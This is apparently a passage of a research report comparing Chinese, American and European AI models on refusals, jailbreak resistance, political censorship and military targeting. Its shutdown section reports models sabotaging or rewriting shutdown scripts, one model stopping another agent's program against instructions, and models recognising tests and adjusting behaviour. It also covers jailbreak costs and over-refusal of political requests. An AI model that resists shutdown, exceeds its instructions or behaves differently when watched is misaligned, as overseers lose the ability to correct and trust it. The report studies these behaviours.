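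Much of the first column depends on what the benchmark counts as harmful. Some requests concern privacy, crime or dangerous instructions, which would worry a teacher in any country. Others concern state governance, "core values", ethnicity and religion, which the benchmark judges by Chinese norms, so refusing them is partly political censorship. The gap in refusal rates between the two countries' models was 28.9 percentage points wider on the second kind. For example, if the Chinese models' refusal rate were 30 points higher on the first kind, it would be about 59 points higher on the second.

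The Chinese models still refused more of the universally harmful requests. This result counts in their favour, and it can be consistent with CAISI's finding on biology, because a model can refuse a pupil's crude request but answer a specialist's technical question. American models may also tend to redirect people instead of refusing. On a separate set of harmful requests, where the right response was to steer the pupil towards something constructive, Claude scored 98% and GPT-5.4 100%.

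All nine models answered at least 98% of the harmless questions, so the high refusal rates did not come from refusing everything. But the models that did best on safety tended to be worse at teaching, with a correlation of −0.83. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training a model to refuse makes it less open in ways that teaching needs. With only nine models, it is just as plausible that the American models happened to teach better and refuse less for unrelated reasons.

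ELBench has conflicts of interest. Shanghai's education commission funded it, and some of its authors appear to have helped build InnoSpark, one of the models it tested. InnoSpark's two versions came last overall, which suggests that the authors reported the results honestly.

### Models missing from the comparison

The American models in CAISI's safeguard tests all came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the best grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. Other American companies do worse. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four American models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted, but xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300.

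Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a similar spread from a public contest in November 2026, in which people tried to break the safeguards of 24 models. The hardest and easiest models to break were both American. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Attackers can try repeatedly, so their overall chance of success is higher than either rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attacker has a better than even chance after six attempts at a rate of 11.4%, and after about 231 at 0.3%. Real attackers learn from their failures and would probably need fewer attempts, but a provider that watches its accounts has far more time to notice an attacker who needs 200 attempts than one who needs six.

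Mistral does not appear in CAISI's assessments, ELBench or Concordia's study of DeepSeek. CAISI's instructions concern Chinese models, and UK AISI joined it in testing one of them. The nearest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's index, which gave Mistral an F for current harms, but that grade does not separate jailbreaks from hijacking or cover shutdown. The comparison on these four properties is therefore between China and the United States, and there is very little evidence for claims that European models are safer or less safe.

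### Shutdown

Refusals and filters guard against people who try to misuse or hijack a model, while shutdown tests examine how the model itself behaves. Concordia's monitoring covers both kinds of risk. Its indices had risen by August 2026, but the rise is hard to interpret because Concordia had launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July. An index that combines capability with safety can also rise simply because models become more capable.

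The usual shutdown test comes from the American group Palisade Research. A model works through simple maths problems on a computer and is notified partway through that the computer will shut down. According to BlueDot, which repeated the test, the model can let the shutdown happen and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown program and carry on. OpenAI's o3, then the company's most capable model, sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs.

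In Concordia's study, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. The higher figure is the relevant one for anyone who downloads the weights.

A second Beijing group, Fangcun AI, tested a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, in October. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when warned only that shutdown was imminent, but in 2% when its instructions told it to allow shutdown, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). In another long task, it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, although its instructions told it not to interfere.

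The drop from 39% to 2% is the most informative of these results. A model trying to preserve itself would presumably resist an explicit instruction too. This one behaved more like a model that treats shutdown as another obstacle to finishing its work. Fangcun's researchers read it the same way, writing that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". This explanation is less sinister, but the behavior is still a risk because people will sometimes forget to include the instruction, and 2% is still one run in 50.

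These figures show that the problem occurs in models from both countries. The figures are not a sound basis for ranking them, because the o3 result is much older than the DeepSeek ones and the testers used different set-ups.

DeepSeek paid for Concordia's study, which is a reason for some suspicion. However, Concordia says that it agreed the fee in advance and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and it published a result that was probably unwelcome to DeepSeek. Fangcun took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, and it found the same kind of behaviour. The two groups tested different models, so the closeness of 40% and 39% may be a coincidence.

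### Models that recognise a test

Both groups warned that the DeepSeek models often seemed to detect that they were being tested. Concordia saw this frequently in its shutdown test and in another standard test of whether agents act against their users, and it advises caution about both results.

Neo Research measured the habit directly, using a version of an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional situation where its goals or continued operation are under threat. The Next Web describes the score as how often a model recognised the test and adjusted its response:

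| Model | Developer | Score for test recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic | Nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 | Z.ai | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 17% |

The American model scored highest. Neo's researchers attribute DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning rather than greater honesty. The model's written reasoning showed that it recognised the fiction, but it did not consistently act on this. If they are right, the problem will grow as models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

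A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it would in real use, in which case 40% is too low an estimate of how often DeepSeek's model would resist a real shutdown. Or it may treat the situation as a puzzle with nothing at stake and rewrite the script because that looks like the clever solution, in which case 40% is too high.

This problem affects some of the four properties more than others. A staged shutdown during a string of maths problems looks little like ordinary work, so a capable model has plenty of clues that it is being tested. But a jailbreak in a test can be word for word the same as one a criminal would send, and a model that recognises the jailbreak and refuses has done what its developer wanted. CAISI's and Gray Swan's jailbreak figures therefore probably reflect how models behave in ordinary use better than any of the shutdown figures do.

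## Political censorship and national values in model answers

Part of the Chinese models' high refusal rate on ELBench came from political topics that most other countries would not treat as harmful. Politics can also affect the answers a model does give. Instead of refusing to discuss the killings in Beijing in 1989, a model can repeat the official line that the Party acted to protect stability. It can also express a moral outlook, such as the view that divorce is usually justifiable. These behaviours can occur separately, so a model that repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan may still answer questions about divorce as the average American would.

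### Why refusal rates mislead

Chinese models refuse political questions more often than Western ones. In a 2026 study in the journal PNAS Nexus, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 sensitive questions. The Chinese models refused 30–60% of them and the Western models at most 3%, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) by CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava.

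A high refusal rate could mean only that a developer made its model cautious about everything. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked this by comparing harmful political requests with non-political ones of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points wider on the political requests. But the study covered only eight models, and about a quarter of the possible ways to shuffle their country labels gave a difference at least as large. The difference also disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were left out.

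Liu and colleagues wrote 72 requests about lawful, non-violent political activity, each in three versions that differed only in where they were set. The four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in a fictional place. General caution cannot explain this difference. Moonshot's Kimi, for example, gave practical advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

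The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests that involved organising other people, compared with 33% of those that only expressed an opinion. The gap remained when the requests supported a government, with 54% of campaigns and 24% of statements refused. Scholars have found a similar priority among China's internet censors, who tolerate much criticism but delete posts that could lead to collective action. The models were less tolerant of criticism than the censors, refusing 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone.

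American models showed a weaker form of the same pattern, refusing 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. Perhaps their developers did not want to help users in China do something that could get those users arrested, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

The Chinese models deflected 23% of the political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English, by recommending official channels or hedging heavily. A count of refusals would also have missed these deflections.

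### Refusals by topic and by tone

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, March 2026) proposed a way to tell censorship from caution. A model that treats a topic as off limits would refuse it however mildly the user asks, while a model whose safeguard responds to risk would refuse more often as the prompts become more extreme.

Frank tested nine small open-weight models, eight from China plus Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The 32 English prompts covered eight topics in four tones, from neutral to provocative, and each had a Western counterpart. The Tiananmen prompts, for instance, had counterparts about Kent State, where American troops shot student protesters in 1970. Another 16 prompts were in Chinese, all accusatory or provocative.

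Frank reports that Chinese models refused questions because of their topic, even the plain "What happened at Tiananmen Square?", whereas Phi-4-mini refused only harsher wordings, such as one that called Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator. The distinction between topic and tone is sound, but the evidence about Phi-4-mini is thin. It refused none of the English prompts and three of the 16 Chinese ones (18.8%), and the Chinese set contained no neutral questions. Tone is also a poor measure of danger, because answering an angry question about Xi does not give anyone the means to hurt people.

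The effect of language is clearer. GLM-Z1, from Zhipu, answered all 32 English prompts accurately and in detail, even the provocative ones, so it evidently had the facts. But in Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. Phi-4-mini's refusals rose by just as much, however, so a change of language can affect an American model too.

Small samples are a particular problem in this field. Frank also screened 46 models, at first giving each model eight prompts on Chinese topics. Moonshot's Kimi K2 seemed to censor Chinese topics 88 percentage points more often than comparable Western ones. With 32 prompts, the gap shrank to nine points.

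In the earlier paper *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried removing all provocation from 3,600 sensitive prompts. Half of the prompts were based on censored tweets, and half were questions about China that they adapted to other countries. They replaced each prompt with a bland one that asked whether the model could answer questions about the topic, and counted a refusal of the bland version as censorship.

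| Model | Developer | Refused original prompts | Refused bland versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta (US) | 63.1% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Alibaba (China) | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI (US) | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta (US) | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | DeepSeek (China) | 25.8% | 11.8% |
| OLMo 7B | Allen Institute for AI (US) | 21.0% | 2.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral (France) | 20.5% | 7.0% |

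The 26.7% rate for Llama 3.1 8B is misleading because it excludes the roughly 87% of replies to the bland prompts that were irrelevant or nonsensical. The model refused about 3.5% of all the bland prompts. With Llama's figure set aside, DeepSeek's model has the highest censorship rate, but DeepSeek built this version on Meta's Llama, so it is not straightforward to classify as Chinese or American.

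The seven models refused prompts about China and Russia most often and prompts about America and France least often. Yadav and colleagues still conclude that country made no real difference, because models that refused often for one country also refused often for the others. The models are now old, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to current products.

### Agreement with the Party's narratives

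CAISI directly measures how much a model repeats the Chinese Communist Party's official line by checking its answers against a list of party talking points for each question. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* defines the "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of those points that the model's answers agree with. For example, a model that agrees with one of four points on one question and neither of two on another gets 25% and 0%, an average of 12.5%.

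CAISI's September 2025 test of DeepSeek used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with 5% of the talking points in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2–3% for the American models, as Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. NIST announced that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading narratives as American ones, but for V3.1 in English the difference was only two or three percentage points.

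Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. The model scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones because the questions changed.

NIST calls a high score censorship, but the score measures how often a model repeats Chinese Communist Party talking points, so a model that refused every question would presumably score close to zero. The score also depends on which narratives American officials attribute to the Party. CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro does not include the score, as it covers only capability and cost.

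Frank's results for Alibaba's Qwen models show that refusals can fall while answers move closer to the official narrative, so counting only refusals can wrongly suggest that models have become freer. Google's Gemini scored the models' answers to the Chinese prompts from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure Party talking points). Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused 25% of the prompts and averaged 4.83 on the rest. Qwen3.5-9B, from February 2026, refused none and averaged 5.00.

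Gemini is not a reliable judge of such fine differences. In a related task, a human agreed with the label for only 14 of the 43 answers that Gemini had called evasive. But people also read the Chinese-language answers of four of the models. They coded 94% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 78% of those from a small DeepSeek model as propaganda, but none of those from Zhipu's GLM-4-9B, 88% of which were accurate. Chinese developers under the same regulator can evidently produce very different models.

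*Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit of four models, found that DeepSeek favours China but also rates some Western leaders highly.

### Spillover into questions about other countries

Models can also repeat the official Chinese line when nobody has asked about China. Estonia's foreign intelligence service studied DeepSeek's answers on the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha and found that they referred vaguely to international concern and added, unprompted, that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue", according to the fact-checking site StopFake. The Estonian report prompted CEIAS to test whether this happens more widely.

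In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries, with Taiwan treated as a separate case. The questions covered topics from cuisine to human rights. Anthropic's Claude scored each answer from 0, if it mentioned China only where relevant, to 3, if official Chinese rhetoric had almost replaced discussion of the country. CEIAS treated a score of 2 or 3 as significant.

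On politically sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 switched to official Chinese messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. Asked how Australia sees the international order, Kimi gave one sentence on Australia and then said that China, under the Communist Party's leadership, upholds peaceful development.

CEIAS flagged 551 of the 5,760 English answers (9.6%), and about two-thirds of those did not address the original question at all. Questions about food, geography or education caused no problems. Whether a country was friendly or hostile to China made no difference. Liu and colleagues found that the country mattered a great deal, but CEIAS did not include China among its countries, so the two findings are compatible.

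Mandarin made the problem much worse for three of the four models. These are the rates of significant Chinese messaging on the ten most sensitive topics:

| Model | Questions in English | Questions in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

Over half of Qwen's English figure comes from a single question, about each country's policy on Taiwan, which it failed 86% of the time. Its failure rate on the other nine topics averaged about 6%. Every model did badly on questions about Taiwan itself, and 81% of the answers contained significant official messaging. Even when asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen began by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

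CEIAS asked each question only once per language and relied on one AI judge. It accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions. The figures therefore reflect what an OpenRouter customer might see, and the models could behave differently when run directly from their weights.

Tests of consumer chatbots have found less difference between languages. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots gave almost identical answers to over 100 prompts across English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. An app's filters may work the same way in every language, which would explain the contrast with bare models, but nobody has shown this. In *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, Lin and Sadeghi (2025) found that five Chinese chatbots failed to give accurate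 information 60% of the time when prompts in English and Mandarin raised false claims that Beijing promotes. Their list of false claims includes the statement that Taiwan is part of China, so the rate partly reflects a judgement on a disputed political question.

Political sensitivity may also affect tasks unrelated to politics, such as coding. According to CEIAS, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. It also found that severe flaws were up to 50% more likely when the prompt included a politically sensitive detail, such as saying the code was for use in Tibet.

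### Moral surveys

Chinese models look much more American on moral questions. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires that people in both countries had already answered. The first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, has 36 statements on matters such as care, loyalty and authority. The second consisted of 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are ever justifiable.

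They treated each set of answers as a list of numbers and corrected for any general tendency to give high or low ratings. They then compared a model's list, *a*, with a person's list, *b*, using cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the two lists have the same pattern of high and low ratings, 0 if the patterns are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

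All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the values survey, the average gap between their similarity to Americans and their similarity to Chinese people was 0.30, and it was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the model it was Chinese, reduced the gap slightly. Like the American participants, the models gave more weight to care for others than the Chinese participants did. They also found homosexuality and casual sex easier to justify, and corporal punishment harder to justify. Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than American ones.

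This is weaker evidence about politics than the paper's title suggests. Haslett and colleagues left out the survey's questions about political regimes because some lacked answers from Chinese participants. A Chinese model would be most likely to follow the Party on those questions. Several of the models, such as GPT-4, are also old. National averages also hide a lot of disagreement within each country. On the moral foundations questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to the answers of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants, though the models leaned towards Americans far more strongly.

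### Explanations and the evidence for them

Researchers can largely rule out lack of knowledge as the reason for political refusals. GLM-Z1 gave facts in English that it withheld in Chinese. Liu and colleagues also asked four Chinese models to classify the requests instead of acting on them. Three did so without refusing, and correctly labelled 95% of the simple political criticism as not organising anyone.

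Frank suppressed the models' internal signal associated with sensitive Chinese topics. In Qwen3-8B, this stopped the refusals, but the model then gave false history, substituting Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen. Frank says that three other models then answered accurately, but their share of accurate answers rose only from 47% to 53%. The experiment shows that the signal affects behaviour, but not that the facts are easy to recover.

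Training must account for some of the official narratives in models' answers, because filters on the developers' websites don't explain them all. CAISI found such narratives when it ran DeepSeek's weights itself, and Frank found them in a test of nine open-weight models.

It is harder to say which part of training is responsible. Waight and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, found state-controlled media in training data and showed that exposure to it can make a model describe the institutions and leaders those media promote more favourably. How much this effect contributes to any particular Chinese model's answers is unknown.

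To explain the results of the moral surveys, Haslett and colleagues suggest that models absorb American values because about half of the text on the web is in English, and because some Chinese developers may have trained on the outputs of American models. Training a model to be harmless may also push it towards the American emphasis on care. They call these explanations speculative because companies keep their training data secret.

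China's content rules are the obvious explanation for which topics Chinese models avoid, and CEIAS also blames them for the spillover. A developer that fears punishment for a forbidden answer more than complaints about an unhelpful one has good reason to train its model to be overcautious. Neither CEIAS nor Liu and colleagues could test this, because outsiders cannot see what developers did to comply. The most plausible explanation is that developers deliberately train models on subjects such as Taiwan but don't shape their views on divorce, which come from the training data.

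### The American order on ideological neutrality

The American government also tries to influence the politics of models, through its choice of which ones to buy. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that Trump signed on 23 July 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

- Truth-seeking. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
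- Ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

The order's examples include a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures. If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem, an agency can end its contract and charge it for removing the model. Vendors can meet the demand for transparency about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). The order also allows exceptions for national security systems.

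The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, issued the detailed guidance that December, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It covers new contracts and, where practicable, existing ones, and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Vendors must measure and disclose their models' political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* adds that agencies must let users report outputs that break the principles, and that the guidance expires in December 2027. In May 2026, an acquisition letter from the Department of Energy added the policy to the department's contracting rules.

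The order's idea of neutrality is partisan in one respect, because the only "ideological dogma" it names is diversity, equity and inclusion. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that because people disagree about what counts as bias or truth, the policy lets the government use contracts to discipline developers with progressive aims. The order is still much weaker than China's content rules, since a company can refuse the government's business and sell its model unchanged to everyone else.

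No study seems to have compared models before and after the order. Tests published since then still find a liberal lean. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), and seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, leaned slightly right on average, but not significantly in statistical terms. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people rated models' answers, and liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok.

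So Trump's order had not made commercial models neutral by the spring of 2026, though it may have shifted them or changed the versions that agencies buy. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* mentions that GPT-5 differed from its predecessors in how forthright it was about politics, and Claude 4 in how earnestly it expressed compassion. These are anecdotes, and Anthropic released Claude 4 two months before Trump signed the order.

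### European models

There is too little evidence to say whether European models have a distinct political character. Liu and colleagues, CEIAS, Haslett and colleagues, and CAISI tested no European models. In Frank's wider screen, Mistral Medium treated Chinese topics and their Western counterparts about equally, as the American frontier models did.

Mistral's older Mixtral model refused the fewest sensitive prompts in the study by Yadav and colleagues. They think this was probably because its developers had done no explicit safety tuning. If so, its openness reflects less safety work rather than a European commitment to free expression. On moral questions, Münker, cited by Haslett and colleagues, found that models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba could be steered towards liberal or conservative values only to a limited degree.

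For Europeans who use foreign models, the language of the question can matter as much as the developer's home country. In an audit, Policy Genome asked six models from different countries seven questions about the war in Ukraine. StopFake reports that DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but that several of its answers in Russian endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details.

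## Military AI: speed of operations and human control

Armed forces use some of the same models as airlines and schools, but under different rules and for different work. An army that uses AI to strike twice as many targets a day cannot undo any of the strikes, whereas a company that saves money by using AI to answer twice as many complaints a day can apologise for its mistakes.

### Output, accuracy and lawful use

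A force's operational output is the number of targets it can identify, assess and strike in a given time. Officers also track decision time, the interval between detecting something and deciding how to respond. Neither figure measures whether the force chose the right targets.

A missile is accurate if it lands where it was aimed, and intelligence is accurate if the building at that spot is correctly labeled on the target list. If a clinic is labeled as a barracks, a perfectly aimed missile will still kill patients.

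To strike lawfully, commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions to verify what they are attacking, and hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. Accountability requires that investigators can find out afterwards who made the decision and on what evidence, and that someone answers for a mistake.

Striking more targets can make these problems worse, as a hypothetical example shows. If a force strikes *N* targets a day, a fraction *e* of its target records are wrong, and reviewers catch a fraction *c* of the wrong ones, it makes *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) wrong strikes a day. With 100 targets, 1% of records wrong and reviewers who catch 80% of the errors, that is 0.2 a day, or one every five days. If AI raises the number of targets to 1,000, the share of wrong records stays at 1%, and the hurried reviewers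 catch only 20% of the errors, the force makes eight wrong strikes a day, 40 times as many as before.

AI could also improve *e* or *c* if someone asks for a feature that does this, such as one that flags a record nobody has updated for years.

### What a human in the decision can do

Nearly every government promises to keep humans involved in military decisions. The promise covers very different arrangements:

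| Arrangement | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each strike beforehand | May have no time to check anything |
| On the loop | Supervises a system that picks and attacks targets, and can stop it | May not notice a mistake in time |
| Out of the loop | Sets the task and its limits, then cannot intervene | Cannot correct a mistake after launch |

When software recommends targets, a person still has to approve the strike, but the software has already selected what that person sees. An officer who gets a one-paragraph summary and a satellite picture can reject the target, but has little basis for doing so. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion, especially when they are busy.

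In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says operators of American targeting systems have so little time to review each case that "mistakes will be made". He adds that a small design flaw can have outsized effects because the machine does so much of the work of combining intelligence.

So the number of seconds and the amount of evidence a reviewer gets matter at least as much as whether there is a reviewer.

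### American, Chinese and European policy

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department introduced in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the appropriate level may be much lower for a ship's gun that shoots down missiles than for a drone over a city. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. The directive does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

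The directive is about weapons. A program that recommends targets to an officer fires nothing, so it largely escapes the review.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an "AI-first" strategy. In it, he told the department to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. He also told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, so that suppliers could not prohibit lawful uses. The strategy left the directive in place, but officials who read both will probably worry more about delays than mistakes.

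Chinese military writers expect war to become "intelligentized", with AI helping to run command systems and drones and analyse intelligence so that one side decides faster than the other. China's 2019 defence white paper described such war as on the horizon, and the Party leadership has since made "intelligentization" one of the aims of military modernisation.

Chinese diplomats put more stress on control. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China told other governments that weapon systems should remain under human control. China's 2022 paper for UN talks divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The features that define unacceptable weapons include lethality, the absence of human control throughout the task, and having no way to be switched off once started. Few generals would want a weapon they could not switch off, and this definition might allow one that chose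 which people to attack but had an off switch.

In February 2026, governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for a summit on responsible military AI. The Chinese delegate, Li Chijiang, promoted "human-centered military artificial intelligence", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China then declined to join the summit's declaration, as did the United States.

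Outsiders can check very little of this against Chinese practice, because China has not fought a major war since 1979 and its army publishes nothing as specific as Directive 3000.09. They have to rely on speeches, procurement notices, military journals and parades, which show what officers want to buy or want others to see. The stated concern for control could still be sincere, because the Chinese army answers to the Party, which has its own reasons to fear a system it cannot control.

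European countries mostly set their own policies on military AI, since the AI Act exempts purely military systems. France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons, but in 2021 its defence ethics committee accepted partly autonomous ones under human command. The French armed forces ministry set up its own AI agency in 2024. Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify and attack targets, which is about as flexible as the word "appropriate" in the American policy. Britain's 2025 defence review called for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors to weapons by 2027. NATO bought a version of the American Maven system in 2025.

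European governments therefore want much the same speed as the Americans and buy some of the technology for it from the same supplier. None of these American, Chinese, French or British texts sets a minimum time for reviewing a target or a maximum number of targets that one person may approve in an hour.

### Maven in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, built by the American software company Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. It had its largest known test in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

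O'Connor reports that the two countries' forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy in Focus, says the system supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. The Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" in March, which gives it long-term status and is meant to secure its funding.

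A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but each target could have been reviewed for much longer. If 50 teams worked in parallel, each could have spent 72 minutes on every target it handled, and planners usually choose the opening targets of a war well before it starts. The rate is good evidence of output but poor evidence of how carefully anyone checked the targets, and there are no public figures for review times.

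Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in March that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Axios, cited by O'Connor, reported that by July Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted". In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed to most oil tankers.

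Feldstein thinks American leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The war fits this view, though it doesn't prove that AI made the outcome worse. The United States also had overwhelming firepower in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and it lost sight of its objectives there for reasons unrelated to AI targeting.

### The Minab school

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November, so most public information comes from officials speaking to reporters.

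The simplest explanation for the strike is an outdated intelligence file. According to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), the site had changed, but nobody had adequately updated the military's file on it. On this account, the error was in the target list, since the missiles went where planners sent them.

A Bloomberg investigation cited officials involved in the internal review who blamed the strike on flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, relays these findings, but its headline names only AI. It also reports that the cuts had gutted the office responsible for protecting civilians, and that commanders relied on AI for work that used to take human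 analysts hours. Press reports also mention ignored warnings.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. That may be true in the narrow sense that the code had no bugs, since former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely performed as programmed. But a targeting system is poorly designed if it puts a building on the list without warning that the record is years old, even if the code processes that record correctly. It is not publicly known whether Maven gave such a warning.

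Larry Lewis, who has advised the US State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, says civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. If AI copies the way a military already works, it can produce the same errors faster. Lewis sees the biggest risk in nobody checking the results afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine makes the decision. Lewis adds that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so suppliers rarely build them.

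People make such mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error under pressure. This weakens any claim that a disaster like Minab required AI, but it is little evidence about whether slower work would have saved the school. The best way to judge that would be to find out whether analysts working at the old pace, with a full staff, would have found the newer images, and only the unpublished investigation could establish this.

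The role of Anthropic's Claude is even less clear. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. A language model in such a system might summarise reports, rank targets or write up paperwork, and only some of these tasks could affect which buildings are bombed.

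Amodei's reply is plausible, because a company can see little of how an army uses its model on a classified network. It is also a serious admission, because without that information the company cannot tell whether the army is keeping to the terms.

Hudson objects that American forces have no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike seriously harms civilians. Such a rule would not have saved the pupils in Minab, but it might have exposed other outdated records before the next 12,000 strikes.

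### From refusing military work to competing for it

Google worked on Maven first. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, it decided not to renew its contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Palantir later became Maven's main supplier. Google dropped its ban on weapons work in February 2025.

Other companies also became more open to military work. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024. In November 2024, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama, and Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to them through Palantir. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million.

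AI companies supply militaries partly for money and partly because of the AI race, since a company that believes a rival's lead would be disastrous has a reason to arm its own side. They also say that democracies need good AI for defence.

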